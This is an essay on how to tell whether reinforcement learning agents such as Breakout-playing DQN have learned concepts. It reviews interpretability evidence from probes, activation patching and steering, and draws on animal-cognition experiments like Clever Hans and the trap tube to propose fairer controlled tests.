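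A network can make the information in its input easier to read, but it can't add information that the input lacks, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. A probe's score therefore means little without comparisons, such as the same probe applied to the raw picture or to an untrained network.

Breakout's paddle shows why. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, scored probes by

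R² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe / squared errors of always guessing the average)

so that 1 is perfect and a negative score is worse than guessing the average. A probe on the raw pixels located the paddle with an R² of 0.999. The paddle moves along a single line, so a weighted sum of the pixels on that line is enough to find it. An equally good score from inside a network would show nothing about what the network had learned. For the ball's horizontal position, the raw pixels gave −1.31, so a good score there would be more informative.

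### From reading a fact to showing that the network uses it

Even when a probe beats these comparisons, the information it reads may not affect the agent's behaviour. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model that learned a board game by reinforcement learning. A probe could read whose turn it was from the model's activity with perfect accuracy. But when the researchers pushed the activity from "X to move" towards "O to move", that change alone did not determine the model's move.

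A probe may also be able to read a fact from a network simply because the fact is visible in the input. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) describes probes that detect whether a maze contains cheese at one particular spot. Their F1 score was 99.9% on the output of the first layer, before the network had done much processing, but only 81% on the layer that produces the action scores. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.

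Researchers can test whether a network uses a fact by changing the activity and watching the output. One method is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some of the activity in one run with activity recorded on a different input. Suppose two Breakout frames differ only in whether the ball is falling to the left or the right of the paddle. Let D be the network's score for "left" minus its score for "right", with D = 3 on the first frame and −3 on the second. The researchers run the second frame but copy in the activity of a few units from the first. If D rises to 1.5, the patch has recovered

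(1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 75%

of the difference, which suggests that those units carry much of what the network uses to choose a direction. Another method, steering, adds a multiple of a probe's weights to the activity.

Any large disturbance can change a network's output, so researchers should also try random changes of the same size. A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because changing one part at a time can miss something that the network uses. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that in 171 of 185 runs on language models, the interaction between two connected parts was over ten times more visible when both were patched together.

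### Atari agents

*Graying the Black Box*, the study that found tunnel-digging clusters in a Breakout DQN, mapped 120,000 game states by the activity of the 512 units in the network's last hidden layer, placing states with similar activity close together. One cluster came from an emulator bug that sometimes lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states values as high as those for other tunnel states. The study takes this as evidence that the network represents how the game works, not only its pixels. But the value estimates are computed directly from this layer, and training raises them wherever high rewards follow, so the network may only have learned that a ball above the bricks is valuable.

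The same study's results for Seaquest show that a network can use information for one purpose and not another. The player's submarine earns a bonus for rescuing divers. States with a collected diver formed their own clusters in the network's activity, and the agent had learned not to surface fully without one. But collecting a diver did not raise the network's value estimates, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. The study did not intervene on this activity, so it can't show which features caused the agent's choices.

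In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) measured more directly what probes can read. They worked out where 22 games store information about their objects in the console's memory. For Breakout, this gave 35 facts, including the paddle's position, the ball's two coordinates and which bricks remain. For each fact, a probe had to pick the exact value from 256 possibilities.

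Most of the networks in this study learned from recorded frames without rewards, so the high scores often quoted from it don't describe game-playing agents. An appendix reports probe results for agents trained with PPO for 50 million frames. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, averaged over the kinds of facts in each game.

| Source of the prediction | Breakout | Pong | Average of 22 games |
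|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Untrained network | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| PPO agent | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Network trained without rewards | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Network trained on the correct answers | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

In Breakout, linear probes read facts about the game less accurately from the trained agent than from a network with random weights. But the PPO agents that supplied the frames, apparently the same ones that were probed, averaged 580 points in Breakout and a perfect 21 in Pong, so they must have responded to something on the screen. Training may discard information the agent doesn't need, such as the ball's exact coordinates in Pong, where the agent only has to move up or down correctly. The agent may also encode positions in a way that a linear probe can't read or, in Pong, follow the opponent. Anand and colleagues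 call these results preliminary, and the average probe scores don't show how well the probes read the paddle's position alone.

Random filters preserve much of the information in an image, which helps explain the untrained network's score. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) left an agent's convolutional layers at their random starting values and trained only the later layers. Two agents trained this way reached expert level in Pong, with scores of 18.4 and 18.7, so playing Pong well doesn't require visual filters that have adapted to balls or paddles.

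Norton also trained agents of this kind on Breakout with reliable controls and then tested them with unreliable ones. Their scores fell by 41% to 93%, but the set of active units in the first trained layer hardly changed. Norton concludes that the representation remained intact and the policy caused the drop. This is plausible because unreliable controls don't change how anything looks. However, the same units can be active and still carry different information. If Norton is right, an agent can fail a transfer test without losing track of the objects on the screen.

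### World models that lose the ball

A learned world model can track the ball poorly even when an agent trains its policy partly on that model's predictions. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five such agents and then examined their world models separately. When a separately trained Pong player controlled the paddle inside each model, the predicted games contained clear errors, with balls vanishing, reversing direction for no reason or bouncing wrongly off paddles.

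To measure the problem, Lu and colleagues froze each world model, trained a new policy entirely inside it and tested that policy in real Pong:

| Agent | Original agent's score | New policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In Pong, four of the five original agents played well, but no new policy trained with the frozen models did. Results in Breakout were mixed. The score fell only from 161.5 to 138.3 with Simulus, but from 36.9 to zero with STORM. Each figure comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 15 to 40 points in all five Pong agents.

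The ball covers so few pixels that a model can omit it and still predict nearly all of the picture correctly. Lu and colleagues therefore trained new models with an extra penalty for errors in the part of the picture containing the ball. The penalty raised the scores of policies trained inside four of the five models by 5.8 to 12 points, though the best still averaged only −1.0.

The researchers suggest that the original agents succeeded because their models kept learning from real games, so the predictions only had to be right for situations close to the agent's current play. When the researchers froze the models partway through training, some agents got worse and others didn't, so continued learning explains only part of the gap. The policies may also have represented the ball better than the models did. Still, these agents show that good play is not evidence of an accurate general model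 of how the ball behaves.

Zhang probed the internal activity of two world models trained on Breakout. The probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in one model and 0.81 in the other, far better than from raw pixels, but its vertical position with an R² of only 0.58 and 0.57. Zhang then shifted the first model's activity along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses the information the probes recovered.

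That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the predicted ball or paddle moved the expected way. Zhang also reports no comparison with random directions, even though a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more.

### Changing an agent's plan in Sokoban

The best evidence that an agent uses the information a probe can read from its network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. Pushing a box into the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had trained for 250 million steps on a large collection of levels. Like DQN, the agent is model-free.

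Bush and colleagues trained probes to read whether the agent would later step onto each square and whether it would push a box off that square. In each case the probe also had to give the direction of the next such move. These facts are about the future, so a probe can't just copy them from the board. A probe given only the 32 numbers that the network held for a square did much better than one given the board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the plans they read from its activity became more accurate.

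They then tried to change the plans. In specially designed levels, the agent or a box could take either a short or a long route, and the agent normally chose the short one. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where it began:

new activity = old activity + probe's direction

An attempt counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The experiment used 200 levels for each kind of route, and the change was made in one of the network's three layers at a time.

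| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe's directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe's directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, which shows why the comparison is necessary. But the probes' directions worked much better, and they produced a route the researchers had chosen in advance. Producing a chosen route is much stronger evidence than changing a network's output in some unspecified way.

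The result counts against the general claim that model-free training can produce only reactions to familiar pictures. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent adjusting its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. But the agent received a symbolic map that marked every wall, so it never had to recognise walls from pixels. It also has a memory and processes each position three times before moving. DQN has neither feature, so the Sokoban result does not show that DQN planned its tunnel.

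### Human concepts in chess and Hex

In board games, probes have found more abstract concepts, though with less evidence that the networks use them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath and colleagues probed its chess network for concepts such as king safety, forks and mobility. They took many definitions from the conventional chess program Stockfish and added 116 of their own. Many of these concepts were easier to read from inside the network than from its input, though the probes did not recover them perfectly. They state that their method measures correlation, not causation.

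*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses a more practical standard, defining a concept as a unit of knowledge and testing for one by checking whether teaching it helps another agent solve a task. The researchers searched AlphaZero's activity for directions associated with its plans, and kept those that helped another program learn and contained information missing from human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions and became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. This suggests that the directions correspond to ideas general enough to teach. But four players are a small sample, and people can learn a useful idea from examples even if the network chooses its moves in some other way.

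In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of play in Hex, where each player tries to connect two sides of a board. One concept they tested was the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other and still connect the pieces. The researchers placed bridges and similar patterns in different parts of the board and arranged each position so that AlphaZero would lose unless it made the connection. By the end of training, it could use all of these patterns to win.

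Moving the bridge around the board is much like moving the tunnel in Breakout, and AlphaZero handled it far better than the Breakout agents did. But Lovering and colleagues did not change the network's activity, and they acknowledge that an agent could also pass their tests by following a more general rule of interrupting an opponent who is about to win.

### A decisive experiment on Breakout

A Breakout network may encode the paddle's position in a way that stops working when the paddle's height or colour changes. The units that a probe reads may respond only to a strip of the usual brightness at the usual height, and tests on ordinary frames could not reveal this.

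A decisive experiment would start with agents that play ordinary Breakout well, some trained with a single paddle height and some with several. Researchers would fit a probe to the agents' activations to estimate how far the ball is to the left or right of the paddle, and compare it with probes fitted to raw pixels and to an untrained network. They would then apply the same probe, without refitting it, to frames with a raised or recoloured paddle.

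Next, with the ball directly above the paddle, the researchers would shift the network's activity to encode a ball ten pixels to the left. An agent that uses this representation should move left, and random shifts of the same size should not have this effect. The researchers would then repeat the shift with the paddle raised or recoloured. If it still steered the agent correctly, the network would have at least part of a concept of a paddle in the working sense. If it worked only with the ordinary paddle, this would support Marcus's view that the agent had learned contingencies. If the probe still read the distance correctly but the agent missed the ball, the problem would lie in how the policy uses the representation.

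A similar experiment could test whether an agent has a concept of a tunnel. Researchers would find the direction in the network's activity that distinguishes walls with a tunnel on the left from unbroken walls, and check whether it also distinguishes walls with tunnels elsewhere. They could then remove that information and test, on nearly finished tunnels like those in *Toybox*, whether the agent stops aiming at the gap.

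Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a Breakout policy. Zhang came closest, but changed the activity of a model that predicts the game rather than a policy that plays it, and tested only the ordinary paddle. Bush and colleagues knew where to make each change in their Sokoban network because it keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Their method would need some adapting for DQN, whose fully connected layer mixes information from the whole screen.

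## Overattribution: what the study of animal minds teaches about such claims

Most of the evidence about what Breakout networks have learned will come from their behaviour until someone runs a decisive experiment inside one. Psychologists who study animals have worked with this kind of evidence for more than a century, and Marcus took the word "overattribution" from them. The opposite error, underattribution, is to deny an animal or machine a capacity that it has. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that psychological tests of AI risk both errors because psychologists designed many of them for people.

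### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. His owner was not cheating, and Hans answered strangers too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by varying what the questioner knew. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong otherwise. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Without realizing it, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them straighten.

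Hans had learned a subtle skill, though not the one people credited him with. In ordinary performances, the right answer always coincided with the questioner's movement, and Pfungst's test separated the two. The Pong agents that seem to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball are a close parallel. The motionless opponent in HackAtari separates the ball's position from the opponent's in the same way.

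Psychologists already had a rule against such mistakes. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) recount in *Position* that George Romanes studied animals in the late nineteenth century by imagining what he would do in their place. Conwy Lloyd Morgan responded with a principle now known as Morgan's canon. Under the 1903 version, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* quotes, researchers should never explain what an animal does by a higher mental process if one that ranks lower on a scale of mental development can fairly explain it.

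Morgan did not think simplicity was a sign of truth, though people often take his canon as a preference for simple explanations. He added that the canon allows explaining behavior by a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has that process.

Critics object that there is no agreed scale for ranking mental processes. The ranking is especially unclear for a neural network. A network could play Breakout using thousands of separate responses to different ball and paddle positions, or using a single internal quantity that tracks the distance between the ball and the paddle. The single quantity is closer to a concept, but it is also the simpler solution.

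Another objection is that the canon biases researchers towards underattribution. A researcher who always chooses the lower explanation when the evidence fits two equally well will seldom overattribute, but will be wrong whenever the higher one is true. The researcher could instead leave the question open.

The lower explanation is usually associative, meaning that the animal has learned to link a cue to a response because the response brought food. On a cognitive explanation, the animal represents something about the world, such as what a trap does, and uses that to decide what to do. Marcus's "specific contingencies" fall on the associative side.

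DQN learned by association in one sense, since reward shaped all its weights. But we can't infer from this how general the result was, because learning from reward could produce either a narrow response to one paddle height or a representation that works at any height.

### Pigeons and pictures of people

The best-known animal test of a visual concept dates from 1964, when the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons colour slides of everyday scenes. Pecking earned the birds food only when a slide contained a person. The people differed in age, clothing, posture and position, and other objects often hid part of them. The pigeons learned to peck faster at slides with people, including slides they had never seen.

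The birds had not merely memorised particular pictures, since the slides were new. But photographs of people also tend to contain other things, which the birds could have used as cues. They sometimes pecked at pictures of cars, boats or houses with nobody in them, which suggests that they relied partly on such cues. A stricter test would show the same scene with and without the person.

Even a pigeon that passed the stricter test might be responding to a mixture of features, such as patches of skin colour and upright shapes. Some psychologists would describe this as association and deny that the bird has a concept. By the working definition, what the bird learned would count as a concept to the extent that it transferred.

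The pigeons had seen people in hundreds of different settings, so their training matters as much to the comparison as their success. Nobody would expect a pigeon trained on a single photograph to recognise people in general. The experiment is therefore more like CoinRun, with its thousands of levels, than like ordinary Breakout. The CoinRun agents that ignored the moved coin show that machines too can succeed on new examples of the same kind by using a shortcut.

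### The trap that could no longer trap anything

The trap tube tests whether an animal understands a simple physical cause. It is a clear tube with a piece of food inside and a hole in the middle that leads to a small trap. The animal has to push the food out with a stick. Pushing from one end works, but pushing from the other drops the food into the trap.

*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) reports results for four capuchins that already knew how to push food out of a tube. After 140 trials each, three still performed at chance level. The fourth was right in 95% of its last 60 trials.

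The successful monkey might have understood the trap, or it might have learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the food, a rule that always works when the trap is in the middle. When the experimenters moved the trap off-centre, so that following this rule could push the food into it, the monkey kept using the far end and succeeded in only 20% of trials. Visalberghi and Limongelli concluded that it had learned an associative rule based on distance.

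Two chimpanzees did better in a similar test, reported in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995). With the trap off-centre, one made a single mistake and the other made three in 30 trials. Limongelli and colleagues took this as evidence that the chimpanzees understood the causal relation. But both made mistakes early in the test, so they may have used the distance rule until it failed and then quickly learned another.

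James Reaux and Daniel Povinelli tried a different control with a chimpanzee called Megan, who had also learned to avoid the trap. They turned the tube over, so that the trap was above the food and could not catch it. Megan still inserted the stick at the far end in 39 of 40 trials. They concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked, because there was no longer any reason to avoid it.

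In a 2005 study, ten university students given versions of the problem avoided every working trap that could be avoided. When the trap was harmless and the food was nearer one end, they used the far end in 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had. When the food was in the middle of a tube with harmless traps, they chose each end equally often. The students clearly understood traps, but they had another reason to prefer the far end, since using it moves the food a shorter distance.

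The study also used diagrams of a table with two rakes, each of which could pull in a piece of food. One side of the table had a hole placed where it could not trap the food. In the two versions of this problem, 15 and 16 of 19 people chose the side without a hole, mostly because it seemed safer. They avoided the harmless hole because they understood holes.

### How much should a failure count?

The human results change how much can be concluded from Megan's behaviour. The effect of any test result on the odds that an animal understands the trap is

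odds after = odds before × P(result if it understands) / P(result if it does not)

Reaux and Povinelli assumed that an animal that understood the trap would choose either end equally often. If so, the probability of 39 far-end choices in 40 is about 1 in 27 billion. But if such an animal behaved like the students, who chose the far end 90% of the time, the probability is about 1 in 15. For an animal that merely has a habit of using the far end, the probability is at most 37%. So the result reduces the odds that the animal understood the trap by a factor of about ten billion on the first assumption, but by less than six on the second.

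These numbers are only illustrative, because chimpanzees differ from students and repeated choices by the same individual are not independent. But they show why it matters how often a learner that has the concept would fail the test anyway. Nobody knows this rate for a network that plays Breakout from pixels. Gamrian and Goldberg's experiment suggests it could be high, because their agent scored close to zero with lines on the background even though it still knew how to return the ball.

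Megan had no reason to change her habit because it still brought her the food, whereas A3C lost points when it missed the ball. The raised paddle is therefore more like the off-centre trap, where the old rule no longer works. The capuchin's mistakes in that test were informative because they followed the distance rule. Vicarious published A3C's scores but not where it moved the paddle, so it is unclear whether A3C's mistakes followed any rule.

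### Rooks, crows and children

Later experimenters looked for better controls than the inverted tube. Seed, Tebbich and colleagues (2006), in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, call that control "conceptually flawed". They used a tube with two traps, one of which was harmless. Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap, and all seven still succeeded when the experimenters changed its appearance. Only one of the seven solved two further tasks that had no single visual feature in common. Seed and colleagues treat this rook's success as suggestive and say it may have abstracted a rule without understanding the unseen forces involved.

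All seven rooks would have seemed to understand traps if the experiment had stopped after the change of appearance, but six would have seemed to have learned nothing general if it had included only the last two tasks. Together, the tests show that most of the birds had learned something that transferred to the new appearance but not to the last two tasks. Deep reinforcement learning agents often show a similar pattern. Rainbow-IQN, for example, performed well when the ball passed through the bricks but badly when the bricks were invisible.

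New Caledonian crows did better still. According to Taylor (2020), three of the six crows tested solved the trap tube, transferred to versions without some of its obvious features and passed the inverted-tube control. They then solved the trap table, which has the same causal structure but looks very different. This is stronger evidence than success with the inverted tube alone, because a rule based on the tube's appearance would not help at the table.

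Horner and Whiten (2007) found that three- and four-year-old children struggled with the trap tube, as chimpanzees did, while five- and six-year-olds mastered it. A task that young children fail can't easily separate animals that have a basic grasp of objects from those that don't.

These experiments have not ended the dispute about animals. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, Povinelli (2020) looks back on two decades of research and concludes that psychologists are stuck on whether other animals engage in higher-order thinking. The methods developed to study animals can expose many bad inferences about machines, but they don't guarantee an answer.

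### The case for caution with machines

Marcus's charge of overattribution is strongest against the video caption saying that the system "realizes" that tunnelling works best, because no one had yet tested whether the system could recognise a tunnel anywhere else.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* turns the same concern into a general rule, which it calls "Morgan's Canon for machine learning". Under this rule, researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain the result. The article gives an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the different paints, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

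One way to apply the rule is to test a simple program that cannot have the ability in question. If it scores as well as the network, the score is not evidence of the ability. Cherep and colleagues describe such a case in simulated walking, where a few oscillators that moved a robot's joints in a fixed rhythm, without using its sensors, were competitive with deep reinforcement learning. The Brute, a program that repeats remembered moves, serves a similar purpose in Atari games.

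Vocabulary can also cause overattribution. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care* (2019), the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina discuss terms such as "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, and call for careful and consistent language when researchers compare artificial and biological intelligence. A reader told that a program "realizes" something will expect it to do many other things that a person who realized it could do. The sentence "The program's value estimate rose before the ball broke through" does not create that expectation. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Shevlin and Halina among those who want AI researchers to borrow methods as well as words from the study of animals.

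The word "concept" can still be useful if researchers say what behaviour would count as evidence for one. Without that definition, two people can accept all the Breakout results but disagree about whether the agent has a concept of a paddle.

### The case against too much caution

Judging other minds against an idealised picture of human thought, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", can lead to underattribution. Someone may demand that a network understand tunnels in the abstract before crediting it with any understanding, although people also rely on familiar cues and fail when a task looks strange. The reasoning behind the inverted-tube test would imply that even the students in the 2005 experiments did not understand traps.

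The primatologist Frans de Waal uses the term "anthropodenial" for a related mistake, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as missing or dismissing a capacity because an animal does not show it in a recognisably human way. Cherep and colleagues similarly conclude from de Waal's work that failing to detect a capacity does not prove it is absent.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone made the point about machines in 2020, using the distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a person or system can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A child, for example, may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) notes that performance can overstate or understate competence, since a student can pass an exam by cheating or fail it through anxiety.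 It argues that researchers studying language models seldom consider that a model may fail a test despite having the ability being tested.

Dogs, for example, did badly in early studies on a test of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. According to Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, later research found that the container distracted the dogs and they tracked it instead of the reward. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs have object permanence.

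Researchers vindicated the dogs by identifying the distraction and testing them without it, not just by pointing out that the test might be unfair. Defenders of a network should do the same, because one could excuse any failure by saying that the network has the competence but could not show it. Gamrian and Goldberg used their translator to do this for the lines on the Breakout background, but nobody has done it for the raised paddle.

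The distinction is also harder to apply to DQN than to a child. A child who misunderstands a question can show what she knows in other ways, such as where she looks or what she says later. A Breakout network can only choose among four moves. If it never uses a concept of a paddle outside ordinary play, even when obstacles to using it are removed, there is little reason to say that it has one. Such a concept is defined as guiding behaviour across changes, so repeated failures under these conditions are evidence that the network lacks it.

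*Just aware enough* discusses a proposal to judge specialised systems by their tasks and general systems by their abilities. Some people may similarly feel that a program that only plays Breakout should be judged by its score alone. The paper accepts that some tasks are so restricted that abilities are irrelevant, but argues that researchers can't assume this in advance for every specialised system. Ordinary Breakout may be such a task, but only tests on altered versions can show whether it is.

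### Testing agents like laboratory animals

The Animal-AI Environment puts this approach into practice in a simulated three-dimensional arena, where experimenters can rebuild animal experiments with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. An agent earns rewards by reaching certain spheres, much as an animal earns food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) reports results on 900 tasks, including a version of the trap tube in which pushing the wrong block knocks the reward into a danger zone.

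Two deep reinforcement learning agents, PPO and Dreamer-v3, trained for 25 million steps on one variant of each task and were then tested on all three variants. In a 2019 competition with the same tasks, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th of 64, and a program that followed a few handwritten rules would have come 27th. PPO would have come 61st, one place below a program that acted at random. Children aged six to ten did significantly better overall than the best systems in the competition, but they also had difficulty with the causal reasoning tasks. An agent's failure on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of a limitation specific to machines.

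A later study shows more clearly how controls help. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could find a reward after it disappeared from view. In one task the reward fell into one of three enclosures, in another into one of several holes, and in a third it rolled to one side of the arena. Each task had control versions with a similar layout in which the reward stayed visible.

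The researchers also wrote a rule-following program that approached rewards it could see and steered around obstacles, but had no memory of hidden rewards. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by this program, by random agents, and by the Dreamer-v3 agent with the best overall score. That agent had trained on the control tasks but not on the tasks with hidden rewards.

| Task | Random | Rule-following | Dreamer-v3 |
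|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosures, reward visible | 13% | 42% | 1% |
| Enclosures, reward hidden | 7% | 11% | 0% |
| Holes, reward visible | 9% | 58% | 70% |
| Holes, reward hidden | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Rolling reward, visible | 7% | 68% | 41% |
| Rolling reward, hidden | 3% | about 48% | 21% |

Dreamer-v3's score of zero with the hidden enclosures is almost no evidence about object permanence, because it did no better when it could see the reward. Its failure with the holes is more informative. It usually succeeded when the reward was visible and almost never when it was hidden, so something about hiding the reward caused the trouble, though the agent had also practised the visible version. With the rolling reward, a 21% success rate is far above chance, but it isn't evidence of object permanence, because the rule-following program did much better without any memory of hidden objects.

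Thirty children aged four to seven passed 74% of the tasks they played. The researchers concluded that only the children showed evidence of robust object permanence.

Vicarious's raised-paddle experiment lacks an equivalent of the visible-reward control, because A3C's score in the ordinary game is missing. The experiment resembles the task with the holes if that score was high, but if it was low, the experiment resembles the task with the enclosures, and A3C's failure is weak evidence about whether it learned the concept of a paddle.

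Experimenters can also check a test by running it on agents whose abilities they already know. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes such a check with 30 artificial agents. Some had object permanence but a weakness elsewhere, some succeeded only in certain contexts, and "fraudster" agents behaved as if they had object permanence when they did not. A good test should distinguish these agents. Animal psychologists can't choose which concepts a pigeon has, but programmers could easily write one Breakout player that calculates where the ball will meet the paddle and another that stores a response for each familiar position.

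More recent work applies the same methods to language models. *CheeseBench* (2026) recreates published rodent experiments and gives the models only a reward signal, without task instructions. This removes an advantage that people had in the HackAtari study, where they read a description of the game before playing. Cherep and colleagues argue that agents built on language models need such behavioural tests because two systems can reach the same result in very different ways.

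### Rules for a fair test

**Controls should separate the ability from everything else the test requires.** An agent should first show that it can play the ordinary game and handle an altered version that doesn't require the concept. *Space or physics?* (2014) describes another kind of control, used with children: a trap box whose cover hid the physical parts but left visual cues that predicted the right choice. Children aged two and a half to four and a half failed with the covered box but could solve the uncovered one, which suggests that they were not solving it by the cues alone.

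**People should take the same test under similar conditions.** Otherwise researchers may expect understanding to produce behaviour that people themselves do not show, as happened with the inverted trap. If an agent gets no instructions and no practice on the altered game, the fairest comparison is with people's first few attempts, before they learn from their mistakes.

Testing agents on one altered version of a task is not enough, because their results, like the rooks', change with the kind of transfer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* recommends tests that clearly differ from training, have a well-defined solution and are difficult for most current models. The last condition helps to find weaknesses, but a researcher who keeps only the tests that models fail will underestimate what those models can do. To measure how general a concept is, experimenters also need changes that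 agents handle well.

**Researchers should state the rival explanations, and what each predicts, before the test.** In the object-permanence study, an agent could have done well on the tasks with enclosures and holes by going to where it last saw the reward. In the rolling task, it could often have succeeded by going behind the largest wall. The researchers combined the tasks because neither strategy would work on all of them. Another lesson from the trap-tube studies is that each explanation should predict a particular pattern of behaviour, because an animal can fail to show a preference for many reasons.

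For the raised paddle, the main explanations predict different movements:

| What the agent has learned | What it should do when the paddle is raised |
|---|---|
| How a paddle works at any height | Move to where the ball will cross the new height, whatever the ball's angle |
| Where to move a paddle at the usual height | Move to the old landing point, so that it returns steep balls but misses some shallow ones |
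| Responses that depend on the exact picture | Move in ways that have little to do with where the ball will land |

The last two explanations both predict missed balls, so an average score can't distinguish between them, but a record of the paddle's position each time the ball came down could.
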